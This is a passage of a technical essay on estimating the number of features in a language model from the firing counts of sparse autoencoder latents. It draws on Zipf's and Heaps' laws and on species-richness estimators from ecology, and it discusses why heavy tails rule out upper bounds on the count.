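3. Repeat this for other cut-offs and keep the one for which the fitted curve is closest to the data. Closeness here means the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
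4. Generate a few thousand artificial datasets from the fitted law, fit each one in the same way, and count how many lie further from their own fit than the real data do. If fewer than 10% do, reject the power law.

The method uses counts rather than ranks. This matters because, as Pilgrim and Hills show, maximum likelihood overestimates s when it treats the observed ranks as the true ones and the true s is below about 1.5. The correct calculation would consider every possible ranking of the true frequencies, which means 3.6 million rankings for ten kinds and too many to compute for a thousand. *Large-scale analysis of Zipf's law in English texts* (2015) describes a simulation in which the data followed a power law exactly, but the ranks had to be estimated from the sample. The estimated exponents were highly biased, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected the power law.

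In *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012) say that Clauset and colleagues' rule for choosing the cut-off can lead to the rejection of a power law even when the data came from one. They propose a simpler rule.

Passing the test does not establish Zipf's law either, because another curve may fit equally well. The main alternative is the *lognormal*, in which the logarithms of the frequencies follow a bell curve. It can look straight on a rank-frequency plot over several orders of magnitude. Clauset and colleagues compute how probable the data are under each distribution and treat the result as undecided if the difference could easily be due to chance.

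They applied these methods to 24 datasets that researchers had thought might follow power laws. Only one, the words in *Moby Dick*, earned their highest rating. Its exponent was 1.05 and the power law passed easily, although the comparison with the lognormal was undecided. But the cut-off was seven uses, so the fit covered about 3,000 of the novel's 18,855 distinct words and left out the other 84%.

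The cut-off is a serious drawback for estimating what is missing. The method suits earthquakes or cities, where the largest values matter most and the researcher can discard the small ones. To count unseen words or latents, we need to know how the curve continues at the rare end, which the cut-off removes. Clauset and colleagues warn that curves indistinguishable within the data can lead to enormously different conclusions outside it. Here the lognormal has a definite total number of kinds, while a power law may not.

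### Slopes measured on dictionaries

Researchers have measured the slope for several dictionaries, using fitted lines or curves:

| Dictionaries | Latents | Ranks | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | about 16,000 | 100 to 10,000 | −0.74 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | about 32,000 | 100 to 10,000 | −0.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 2 (K largest) | 16,384 to 65,536 | central region | −1.20 to −1.00 |
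| GPT-2 small (K largest) | not fixed | most of the list | about −1.0 |

The first two rows are from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models.

The third row is from *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025). They trained three dictionaries on 50 million tokens and counted firings on another 100,000. The Zipf fits had an R² between 0.87 and 0.89, but the rarest latents fired much less often than the fitted line predicted.

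Ayonrinde analysed dictionaries that Gao and colleagues had released and fitted a slightly different curve, in which frequency is proportional to 1/(r + b)^s. The constant b flattens the curve at the top of the list. For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, b was about 6.8 and s about 1.0. R² was 0.982 over the whole list and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. Latents below rank 20,000 again fired less often than the curve predicted.

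These slopes differ too much to be estimates of one universal number. One reason may be that the fits cover different ranges of ranks. Peter and Søgaard's fit probably includes part of the steep fall at the end, which the other fit mostly avoids by stopping at rank 10,000. Rank 10,000 is also 61% of the way down the narrower Gemma Scope list but only 31% of the way down the wider one. If both lists steepen towards the end, this difference in coverage could explain why the narrower one has the steeper slope.

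The range cannot be the whole explanation, because Ayonrinde's slope of about −1 fits well between ranks 100 and 20,000. The dictionary design may matter, since both sets of K-largest dictionaries have slopes near −1 and both JumpReLU dictionaries have shallower slopes. But the two groups also differ in network, layer and amount of training, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

The number of active latents also constrains the curve's shape. Peter and Søgaard's widest dictionary keeps 256 latents active on each token, so the latents' frequencies must add up to 256. If the slope were −1.00 at every rank, the most common latent would need a frequency of 22, but no frequency can exceed 1. The curve must therefore be flatter than the fitted line among the most common latents. It is steeper among the rarest, so the reported slope is an average over a curve that bends.

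Sample size probably explains less than one might expect. If a dictionary of 16,384 latents followed a slope of −0.74 throughout, with C = 0.4, its rarest latent would still fire about 30 times in 100,000 tokens, often enough to estimate its frequency fairly accurately. A sample like Peter and Søgaard's would distort the plot only if many latents were already much rarer than that. For words, *A scaling law beyond Zipf's law and its relation to Heaps' law* (2013) mentions that Zipf and others found larger exponents in longer texts, whereas here a small sample has a steep slope.

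Training is a more likely cause of the fall at the end. Ayonrinde suggests that the rarest latents are underused because a latent that rarely fires gets few updates, which makes it less useful, so it fires even less. Peter and Søgaard's dictionaries may have had many such latents, because they were trained on at least ten times less text than Gemma Scope's. If this is right, the fall reflects the dictionary more than the rarity of the network's features.

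Latents from models that search for documents have a similar curve. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents, with 16 active per token, on such models. They then counted how often each latent in one dictionary occurred in a large collection of web passages. The most frequent latents occurred almost everywhere, and after them the curve was less steep than the one for ordinary words. They call the distribution approximately Zipfian, and it was close enough for a search formula designed for words to work on latents.

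None of this shows that features follow Zipf's law, because latents and features do not match one to one. Artificial test data cannot show this either, because researchers choose how often each feature fires. *SynthSAEBench*, for instance, uses a Zipf curve by default on the grounds that concepts in natural data follow one.

### Converting slopes into exponents

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* seems to convert slopes to α incorrectly. It defines a feature's frequency as proportional to r^(−(1 + α)), so α = s − 1, and its measured slopes of −0.57 to −0.74 give α between −0.43 and −0.26. But it infers from those slopes that α is about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents match features one to one. Those values would require slopes between −1.5 and −1.7.

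The sign of α matters for counting features. If α is positive, s is above 1, and the number of features active per token can be finite even if the list of ever rarer features is endless. A negative α puts s below 1, so the list cannot follow the same line forever. The paper's theory of how dictionaries allocate their latents assumes a positive α, so it does not cover the measured slopes if they are taken at face value.

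The same paper gives a second estimate of α, which it calls highly speculative. If features are the units that language models learn one by one as they grow, α should equal the exponent for how a model's error falls with its size. Published values of 0.07 and 0.34 for that exponent would make s 1.07 or 1.34. Features could then have a steeper curve than the latents researchers have measured, but nobody has directly observed such a curve.

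### A limit from the number of active features

When s is below 1, a Zipf fit gives an upper limit on the number of features. The firing frequencies of all features add up to W, the average number active per token, and the fitted frequencies fall slowly enough that their sum reaches W after a finite number of features.

The argument is familiar for words, whose frequencies must add up to 1. Boytsov (2017), in *A Simple Derivation of the Heap's Law from the Generalized Zipf's Law*, notes that Zipf's original law, with s = 1, cannot hold for arbitrarily large texts because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the most common word made up a tenth of a text, the frequencies of the 12,400 or so most common words would already add up to 100%.

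For features with s below 1, the sum of C × r^(−s) over the first N ranks is approximately

C × N^(1−s) / (1 − s).

Setting this equal to W and solving for N gives the rank at which the total runs out:

N ≈ [(1 − s) × W / C]^(1/(1−s)).

To use the formula we need C and W. Suppose that C is 0.4, so that the line starts with a feature active on 40% of tokens, and that at most 300 features are active on an average token. These are illustrative values, not measurements. The limit then depends on s as follows:

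| s | Largest possible number of features |
|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.7 million |
| 0.70 | 69 million |
| 0.74 | 640 million |
| 0.78 | 12 billion |
| 0.90 | 6 billion billion |
| 1.00 | a number with over 300 digits |

The slopes of the two Gemma Scope dictionaries give limits that differ by a factor of over 900. Even raising s from 0.74 to 0.78 increases the limit almost twentyfold. Doubling W or halving C also multiplies the limit, by 5 when s is 0.57 and by 14 when s is 0.74.

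W is particularly hard to know. The average number of active latents is easy to measure, but researchers largely choose it when they train the dictionary. The number of active features is a property of the network and includes features that no latent represents. Setting W to the average number of active latents would assume that these missing features contribute nothing. For example, with C = 0.4 and s = 0.74, the first 16,384 ranks account for about 18 active latents per token, so if we set W to 18, the formula returns roughly the width of the dictionary.

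The limit also holds only if the slope stays the same. The Gemma Scope fits end at rank 10,000, so a limit of 640 million requires the line to continue to a rank 64,000 times higher. The sum shows only that the list must either end by then or become steeper. If it becomes steep enough for s to exceed 1, the sum sets no limit on the number of features. With s = 1.1 and C = 0.4, even an endless list would add up to only about four active features per token. Most of Peter and Søgaard's exponents are above 1.

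### Heaps' law

Steepening is common in practice. For words, the evidence comes from how quickly new ones appear as a text grows. *Heaps' law* describes this growth: the number of distinct words in a text of n words is roughly

V(n) = a × n^h,

where a is a constant and h is between 0 and 1. If h is 0.5, a text must be four times as long to contain twice as many distinct words. According to *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024), the law typically holds over a few orders of magnitude, after which growth becomes slower and slower.

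Zipf's law implies Heaps' law. A word of frequency p has probably appeared by the time the text is 1/p words long. After n words, we should therefore have seen roughly the words with C × r^(−s) above 1/n, which are the first (Cn)^(1/s) on the list. So h should be about 1/s when s is above 1. When s is below 1, Lü and colleagues find that the number of distinct words grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. If the frequencies are fixed, this growth can continue only until nearly every word on the list has appeared.

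Lü and colleagues also show that h = 1/s is exact only for infinitely long texts. They derive a better formula for finite ones, which was more accurate on 34 of 35 datasets. For s = 1 it becomes

V × ln V = n.

For Shakespeare's 884,647 words, this predicts about 78,500 distinct words, growing with an exponent of about 0.92, but he used only 31,534. The actual growth exponent at that length is the share of his distinct words that he used once, 14,376/31,534 or 0.46. This is typical of language, for which *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) gives standard values of about 1 for s and about 0.5 for h. A single Zipf line cannot produce both values. Common words follow a slope near −1, but the frequencies of rarer words fall off faster.

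The counts of rare words show the steepening directly. Adding up the Poisson probabilities along an endless Zipf list with s above 1 gives the ratio

f2/f1 = (1 − 1/s)/2.

For Shakespeare, the ratio of words used twice to words used once is 4,343/14,376, or 0.30, which corresponds to an s of about 2.5. Extending a line fitted to the common words would predict far too many new ones.

The formula also provides a quick check for a dictionary, because the ratio stays below one half however large s is. In the invented table the ratio is 500/900, or 0.56, so no infinite Zipf list with s above 1 fits the rare end. Either the frequencies there fall off faster than any power law, or the list ends.

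We should expect that from a dictionary with a fixed number of latents. Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico (2026), in *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling*, argue that Zipf's and Heaps' laws arise whenever someone samples kinds with very uneven frequencies, whatever produced the unevenness. The number of distinct kinds found must eventually level off because every real system is finite, but in most of their datasets it had not yet done so. The exceptions were financial and genetic data, in which researchers already knew almost all the kinds. A dictionary resembles these exceptions because we know how many latents it has, but the network's features may be more like words, with new ones still appearing as the sample grows.

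### Finite Zipf–Mandelbrot models

To estimate a vocabulary from such data, linguists can build the end of the list into the formula. The *finite Zipf–Mandelbrot model* assumes

p(r) = C / (r + b)^s for ranks 1 to N,

and no words beyond rank N. It has the same constant b as Ayonrinde's curve, which the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot added to Zipf's law to describe the most common words better. The frequencies must add up to 1 for words, or to W for features, and this determines C once we know the other three numbers.

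To fit the model, we first work out what it predicts for a sample. *Stochastic model for the vocabulary growth in natural languages* (2012) treats each word's appearances as an independent Poisson process, so the expected number of distinct words after n draws is the sum, over ranks 1 to N, of

1 − e^(−n·p(r)).

Similar sums give the expected f1, f2 and so on. We then find the s, b and N that best reproduce the observed counts, and take N as the size of the vocabulary. Unlike Chao's bound, this estimates the total itself, as long as the frequencies follow the assumed curve.

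The weakness is that the counts contain little information about N. Consider two lists with C = 0.4, s = 1.5 and b = 0, one with a million kinds and the other with 10 million. These are the expected results after 100,000 draws:

| Kinds on the list | Kinds seen | Seen exactly once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,053 | 2,009 |
| 10 million | 3,108 | 2,064 |

The longer list has nine million more kinds but only 55 more singletons, and chance makes the number of singletons vary by about 45. Changing the exponent s by 0.01 would change that number by about 140, so a tiny error in s can hide a tenfold difference in the total number of kinds. With 10 million draws, the two lists would be easy to tell apart if their frequencies followed the formula exactly, which real frequencies never do.

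Errors in the other direction are just as likely, because the assumed N affects the fitted exponent. Pilgrim and Hills discuss Hanel and colleagues' estimator for finite lists, which works better than the usual one when N, the number of possible kinds, is known. N is often unknown, though, and the value chosen for it can then change the result substantially. Researchers who study Zipf's law in language usually avoid choosing N by treating the vocabulary as unlimited.

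Pilgrim and Hills argue that even a perfect estimator for the formula would be biased on real texts, because people do not draw words independently from a fixed list. They tried two versions of a simulation-based method, which generates artificial texts with many different exponents and keeps those that resemble the real text. On artificial data, the method was much less biased than ordinary maximum likelihood, but on books the two versions disagreed about the exponent. This is discouraging, because the method would also have to estimate N correctly, and latent firings are no closer to independent draws than words are.

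When we fit the model to latents, it estimates where the list of *observable* kinds ends, and in a dictionary that list ends at its width or earlier. We could therefore use a good fit to the firing counts to estimate how many of the silent latents will eventually fire. To estimate the number of features instead, we would have to assume that training caused the fall at the end of the list, ignore it, and extend the curve from the more common latents. The data would then no longer determine N, and only an assumed limit on W could end the list.

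## Why a heavy tail rules out an upper bound

With the finite Zipf–Mandelbrot model, we could hardly distinguish a list of one million features from a list of ten million. A better formula would not have solved the problem, because no sample of text can give an upper limit on the number of features unless we assume something about how rare the rarest ones are. This matters most when frequencies have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very many rare features together make up a noticeable share of all sightings. The sample then probably missed many even rarer features.

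### A billion features that leave no trace

Suppose that we could detect every feature of a network directly, whether or not a dictionary has a latent for it. Now imagine a second network that has the same features plus a billion more, each active on one token in 10¹⁵. In a million tokens, the extra features produce on average

10⁹ × 10⁶ / 10¹⁵ = 1 sighting.

Suppose a network has a billion features that each fire once per 10¹⁵ tokens on average. In the invented sample of 100,000 tokens, the expected number of firings from all of them together is 0.1, so there is a 90% chance that none appear. If one does appear, it adds one singleton (a feature seen exactly once) to about 900, a count that already varies by about 30 through chance. A sample of 10¹⁵ tokens would reveal many of these features but give almost no information about another billion that are a billion times rarer.

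Other facts about the network, such as how many weights it has, might exclude some of these possibilities. The firing counts cannot.

This makes a general upper limit impossible. Suppose a formula gives a 95% upper limit, meaning a number at least as high as the true feature count in 95% of samples, however often the features fire. For the larger network, the formula must return at least a billion in 95% of samples. But 90% of the larger network's samples contain none of the extra features and look like samples from the smaller network. The formula must therefore also return at least a billion in at least 85% of samples from the smaller network, even if that network has only 12,000 features.

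The problem gets worse if we add a trillion features that are each active on one token in 10²⁰. The samples now match 99.9% of the time, so the limit must be at least a trillion in 94.9% of samples from the smaller network. Repeating this with ever more and ever rarer features shows that a valid 95% upper limit must be infinite in at least 95% of samples.

Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, prove the same result for the ratio of unseen to seen kinds, using a model in which the frequencies of all kinds come from one unknown distribution. Their result for the number of kinds itself is slightly weaker. If each kind has a 50% chance of appearing in the sample, a valid 95% upper limit is infinite in at least about 60% of samples. They quote I. J. Good, who doubted that anyone could usually find more than a lower bound on the number of species, because there could easily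 be a great many extremely rare ones.

### Why lower bounds survive

This argument doesn't rule out a lower bound, because the network must have at least the features that appeared in the sample, however many rare, unseen ones we add. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) describes the same asymmetry for other quantities, such as the number of peaks in a distribution. We can conclude from a sample, with 95% confidence, that there are at least three peaks, but not that there are at most three, because a fourth could be too small to notice. The lower bound is the smallest number of peaks among all the distributions that fit the data reasonably well.

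Mao and Lindsay apply this procedure to 2,586 fragments of gene transcripts, in which biologists had found 1,825 genes, 1,434 of them only once. The procedure shows with 95% confidence that there are at least 1.4 unseen genes for each one seen, or about 4,400 genes in total. Chao1 gives a higher figure of 5,889, but it estimates a minimum and has no such guarantee.

Mao and Lindsay also show that Chao1 is the first in a series of lower bounds. The next one uses f1 to f4. If m₁ = f1, m₂ = 2f2, m₃ = 6f3 and m₄ = 24f4, the minimum number of unseen kinds is

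(m₁²m₄ − 2m₁m₂m₃ + m₂³) / (m₂m₄ − m₃²).

The bound after that uses f1 to f6, and so on. If we knew the expected counts exactly, these bounds would rise towards the true number of unseen kinds. With observed counts, the random error soon becomes too large. These are the results for the invented dictionary, with standard errors that assume latents fire independently:

| Counts used | Minimum number of unseen latents | Standard error |
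|---|---|---|
| f1 and f2 | 810 | 71 |
| f1 to f4 | 1,193 | about 290 |
| f1 to f6 | 1,450 | about 1,600 |

In this model, the expected counts therefore determine the total in theory. But a tiny change in the expected counts can correspond to an enormous change in the total, and a real sample always leaves some uncertainty about the expected counts.

### Identical counts, different totals

With few sampling occasions, even the exact expected counts may not determine the total. Link (2003) warned in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that reasonable models can predict essentially the same observations for populations of very different sizes.

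*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) includes an example in which biologists try to catch the same animals on six occasions. The data have two possible explanations. Either the animals' chances of being caught on each occasion are spread evenly between 0.0085 and 0.76, or every animal has one of three chances, 0.16, 0.45 or 0.69. Among the caught animals, both explanations predict exactly the same proportions caught once, twice and so on. But for every 100 animals caught, the first implies 22 uncaught animals and the second 15. Under both explanations, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once, so the difference doesn't come from animals that are nearly impossible to catch.

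Another example has five occasions and compares two standard curves for the chances of capture, the logit-normal and the beta. The table shows the expected number of animals caught once, twice and so on, per 100 caught:

| Curve | Once | Twice | 3 times | 4 times | 5 times | Uncaught animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 83 |
| Beta | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.6 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 156 |

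Only an extremely large sample could tell these two apart.

Other statisticians have defended such models. *On identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini) proves that the data do determine the distribution of capture chances within commonly used families of curves. Link accepts that a biologist who knew the curve was a beta could estimate the total, but sees no reason to prefer a beta to a logit-normal. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that a fuller version of the likelihood makes the model's parameters identifiable. But the resulting estimates of the uncaught share converge to the highest lower bound the data can support, so this method also gives only a minimum.

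The warning is especially relevant when each sampling unit is a whole dictionary, because a study with five or six occasions is more like a comparison of a few trained dictionaries than like 100,000 tokens of text.

### Chao1 on an endless power law

Chao1 remains a valid lower bound when the tail is heavy, but it can look much more like an estimate of the total than it is. Suppose a network had an endless list of features whose frequencies followed Zipf's law with s above 1. Let h be 1/s, the exponent in Heaps' law. Ayed and colleagues derive how many features of such a list should appear exactly once, exactly twice and so on in a large sample. As shares of the number of distinct features seen, these are

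f1 ≈ h × seen

f2 ≈ ½h(1 − h) × seen.

Chao's formula for the unseen, f1²/(2f2), then gives h/(1 − h) times the number seen. Adding the features already seen gives a total of

seen / (1 − h).

The estimate is therefore always the same multiple of the number seen. The multiple is 3 if s is 1.5, 6 if s is 1.2 and 11 if s is 1.1. Here are the expected results for s = 1.2 if the most common feature is active on 40% of tokens:

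| Tokens | Features seen | Chao1 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 38,000 | 228,000 |
| 10 million | 1.8 million | 10.6 million |
| 1 billion | 82 million | 492 million |

The true number of features is infinite, so all of these lower bounds are correct. But with 100,000 tokens, the usual 95% interval would run from about 220,000 to 237,000, which looks precise. A researcher who mistook it for an interval around the total would find it badly wrong after running more text.

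Shakespeare's word counts fit this pattern fairly closely. He used 46% of his distinct words only once. On an endless list with h = 0.46, Chao1 would give 1.84 times the number of distinct words seen, and his actual counts give 1.75 times.

A simple check is to compute Chao1 for a quarter of the sample, then half, then all of it. If the estimate keeps growing in proportion to the number of features seen, it mostly reflects the size of the sample. If it levels off, the sample probably includes most of the features common enough to appear in a sample of that size, but there could still be a billion much rarer ones.

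### Why the same tail helps Good–Turing

The missing mass of this endless list is easy to estimate. A sample of 100,000 tokens should contain about 31,700 singletons, so Good–Turing predicts about 0.317 new features on the next token. If features are active independently, the typical error is 0.6% of that estimate, because the chance effects on so many rare features largely cancel out.

The missing mass is harder to estimate, relative to its size, when the tail is light. Suppose each draw shows one kind, and the kinds have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The expected number of singletons is about 1.4, however large the sample. About one sample in five has no singletons, and for those samples Good–Turing estimates the missing mass as zero. The absolute error is tiny because the true missing mass is tiny, but the relative error is 100%.

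Ohannessian and Dahleh showed in 2012 that Good–Turing's relative error shrinks to zero for power-law tails but not for lists like 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no estimator's relative error shrinks to zero for every set of probabilities. Their proof starts from that same list and splits every kind after the first into two, one with a quarter of the original probability and the other with three quarters. The estimator is given no information about which of the two has the larger share.

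Suppose a sample contains every kind up to the first member of some pair and nothing beyond it. If that member is the less probable one, the missing mass is 7/5 of what it would be otherwise. The sample looks the same in both cases, so no estimator can be right in both. Mossel and Ohannessian choose the order within each pair to work against a particular estimator, building a list on which it keeps failing as the sample grows. But they prove only that the relative error exceeds about 1 in 10,000 with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and they did not try to improve these figures.

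Ayed and colleagues prove a similar result for features. To prove it, they choose the frequencies at random so that after n tokens, the missing mass almost exactly follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(n + 1), whatever the sample contained. The counts are therefore practically useless for estimating the missing mass. Even the best guess would be within 10% of the true value only about 7% of the time, and a larger sample would not improve this.

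They also show that the relative error of f1/n converges to zero as the number of tokens grows if feature frequencies are *regularly varying*. This means that the number of features with a frequency above x grows roughly as x^(−h) as x shrinks, with h between 0 and 1, possibly multiplied by a factor that changes more slowly than any power of x, such as a logarithm. The proof assumes that features are active independently of one another.

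A heavy tail therefore makes the missing mass easier to estimate but the number of features harder to estimate. Each unseen feature contributes to the missing mass in proportion to its frequency, so the billion hidden features would add only 0.000001 to it altogether. But each of them adds one to the number of features, just as the most common feature does.

### What extra assumptions make possible

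We can get an upper limit by assuming a minimum frequency. If every feature is active on at least one token in k, the number of unseen features is at most k times the missing mass, by the same reasoning that limited the number of common unseen latents. With a missing mass of 0.009, as in the invented table, the limit is 9,000 unseen features if the minimum frequency is one in a million, and 9 million if it is one in a billion. The limit therefore depends at least as much on the assumed minimum as on the missing mass, which comes from the sample.

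Other methods need fewer draws under the same assumption. Valiant and Valiant, and later Wu and Yang, showed that when each draw shows one kind, about k/log k draws are enough to estimate the number of kinds to within a small fraction of k. If k is a billion, this is roughly 50 million draws, give or take a constant factor. Orlitsky and colleagues note that these results assume the minimum frequency is known. The error is also relative to k, not to the true number of kinds. An error of 1% of a billion is 10 million, which is too large to be useful if there are only a million kinds.

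In ecology, there is a limit to how rare a species can be, because it must have at least one living member. A feature arguably has a similar minimum of one occurrence in the training text, because a network cannot learn a property that never occurred there. But if that text had 10 trillion tokens, a missing mass of 0.009 would still allow 90 billion unseen features.

Assuming regularly varying frequencies makes longer forecasts possible. Eriksson's power-law formula for the number of new kinds uses f1 divided by the number of kinds seen as its estimate of h. Eriksson proves that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−h/2). Forecasts can then be accurate even if the extra sample is almost exp(n^(h/2)) times as large as the original, far beyond the log n limit that applies without assumptions. Favaro and Naulet had already reached nearly the same range with a more complicated estimator.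 Eriksson's proof again allows features to be active together, up to a fixed number per token.

This guarantee requires the frequencies to stay very close to a power law down to zero, and no sample can confirm this for features too rare to appear in it. In Eriksson's tests on five datasets, the power-law estimators did not consistently beat the others, even for large extrapolations. They also cannot estimate the total number of features, because the number of new features they predict grows without limit.

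Bayesian methods express the assumption as a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible lists of frequencies. A common choice for species is the *Pitman–Yor process*, which Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, review. Under this prior, the probability that the next draw shows a new kind is

(θ + h × seen) / (θ + n),

where h again controls how heavy the tail is and θ is a second parameter. They show that when the model is correct, a growing sample reveals h but never θ. A likely reason is that θ mainly affects the early draws. Once the sample contains many kinds, θ is small compared with h × seen, so further draws say little about it. Even in the limit of endless data, conclusions about θ still depend on what the researcher assumed about it beforehand.

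The same happens with the total number of features. Suppose a researcher considers the two networks in the first example equally likely and knows which features they share. If none of the extra billion features fires in 100,000 tokens, the probability that the network is the larger one falls only from 50% to 47.5%. A Bayesian interval for the total can be finite, but its upper end mostly reflects the researcher's prior beliefs about rare features.

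### Measuring diversity by frequency

Some ecologists recommend reporting a measure other than the number of species. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues, 2013) examined a sample of 26,079 DNA sequences from Brazilian soil, which belonged to 2,880 species of bacteria. The paper constructed three hypothetical communities with 10,000, 100,000 and a million species. In each, the very rare species made up 0.5% of individuals. At any sample size up to that of the real one, a sample from any of the three would be expected to contain the same number of species as a sample of the soil data.

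It can be impossible to tell even which of two communities has more species. In another of their examples, one community has a twentieth as many species as the other, but its Chao1 estimate is nearly ten times as high. This is because it has 15 times as many species with a frequency above one in a million, while most species in the other community are too rare to detect. Someone comparing two networks by their Chao1 estimates could likewise conclude that the one with fewer features has more.

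Haegeman and colleagues propose measures that give less weight to rare species. Let u be a kind's share of all sightings, which for a latent is its firing frequency divided by the average number active per token. The *Hill number* of order q is

(Σ u^q)^(1/(1−q)).

At order 0, the Hill number is the number of kinds. At order 1, where the formula is taken as a limit, it is the *Shannon diversity*, e^(−Σ u ln u). At order 2, it is the *Simpson diversity*, 1/Σu², which is 1 divided by the probability that two random sightings are of the same kind. If all kinds are equally frequent, every order gives the number of kinds, so we can read a Hill number as an effective number of kinds.

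For example, take a dictionary of 16,384 latents whose frequencies follow a Zipf line with C = 0.4 and s = 0.74. Its Shannon diversity is about 6,000 and its Simpson diversity about 750. Adding a billion features that are each active once in 10¹⁵ tokens would raise the order-0 diversity (the number of features) to over a billion, but it would raise the Shannon diversity by about 0.01 and the Simpson diversity by about 0.0001.

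Haegeman and colleagues calculate a low and a high estimate for each order to find out which orders a sample can determine. The low estimate assumes unseen species are about as common as the rarest ones seen, and at order 0 it equals Chao1. The high estimate assumes each unseen species has a single member. The two estimates are very far apart at order 0 and equal at order 2. In a simulated community of a million species, they were almost equal for every order above 1, even with a sample of 100 individuals. In nine microbial datasets, the estimates were reliable from order 1 upwards.

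Shannon diversity is less reliable than Simpson diversity when the missing mass is large. Splitting each rare species into 100 equally rare ones raises Shannon diversity by only 2.3% if the rare species make up 0.5% of all individuals, but by 26% if they make up 5%. Haegeman and colleagues estimated that unseen species accounted for between 0.1% and 5% of individuals in their datasets, so both cases are realistic.

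According to Chiu and Chao, ecologists have reached a consensus on Hill numbers after long disputes about how to measure diversity. Statisticians are still developing ways to estimate them. McGregor, Parsons and colleagues (2026) use an extension of the Pitman–Yor prior to do this in *Microbial Diversity Estimation and Hill Number Calculation Using the Hierarchical Pitman‐Yor Process*.

Simpson diversity would be easy to calculate for a dictionary. If a latent fired k times in n independent tokens, k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of its squared firing frequency. Dividing the square of the average number of active latents per token by the sum of these estimates over all latents gives the Simpson diversity. This could show whether one dictionary spreads its activity over more latents than another. But it would not help rule out a dangerous mechanism, because a feature that is active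 once in a billion tokens hardly affects the result, however important the feature is.

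## How rare a concept must be before a dictionary has no latent for it

A researcher can look for features that a dictionary lacks by listing concepts the network evidently knows and checking how many of them have a latent. Templeton and colleagues did this for their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries and found that whether a concept has a latent depends largely on how often it comes up in text.

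### Checking a list of concepts

To find out whether a dictionary had a latent for Richard Feynman, researchers gave Sonnet the phrase "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded which latents fired on the last token. They then had Sonnet describe what each of the five most active latents responds to, and a person judged whether Feynman was the most important part of any description. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, but one for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, narrowly qualified.

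By this test, the widest dictionary had latents for about 60% of London's 32 boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all and name dozens of streets in many of them.

Templeton and colleagues considered only the five most active latents for each concept, whatever the dictionary's width. Their test can therefore miss a latent that ranks sixth, and up to 300 were active on an average token. But the limit also makes the test less likely to find false matches merely because a dictionary is wide. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes this problem in dictionaries for image models. When researchers search a whole dictionary for the latent that best fits a concept, the fit improves with width even if the dictionary is untrained, because more latents mean more chances of a coincidence.

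### A threshold near one over the number of alive latents

They then measured the effect of frequency in four categories of 100 to 200 concepts each: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and a wide range of frequencies, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The counts were imperfect, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb.

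Elements that came up often almost always had a latent, and those that came up rarely or never did not. Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The *inclusion threshold*, the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of having its own latent, was similar across the four categories. In each dictionary it was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents, meaning those that fired at least once in 10 million tokens:

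| Width | Dead latents | Alive latents | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

Multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents made the results for the three dictionaries fall on roughly the same curve. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic frequency scale, so the chance that a concept has a latent rises gradually around the threshold. For example, a concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens has a rescaled frequency of 0.2 in the narrowest dictionary and 2.3 in the widest, so it probably has a latent in the widest but not in the narrowest.

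Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law may explain this pattern. If a dictionary had exactly one latent for each of the M most common features, the threshold would be the frequency at rank M, which is C × M^(−s). If s is 1 and C is a little below 1, this is slightly less than 1/M, as they observed. If s were 0.74, one of the slopes measured on Gemma Scope latents, the threshold would have fallen only sixfold between the narrowest and widest dictionaries, but it fell about elevenfold.

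If the pattern continues, a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to have one for a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens. If a concept must appear a fixed number of times during training to get a latent, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of text, so going from 12 million alive latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much compute, if the share of dead latents stayed the same.

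A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The dictionary may represent the boroughs that lack their own latents in a similar way.

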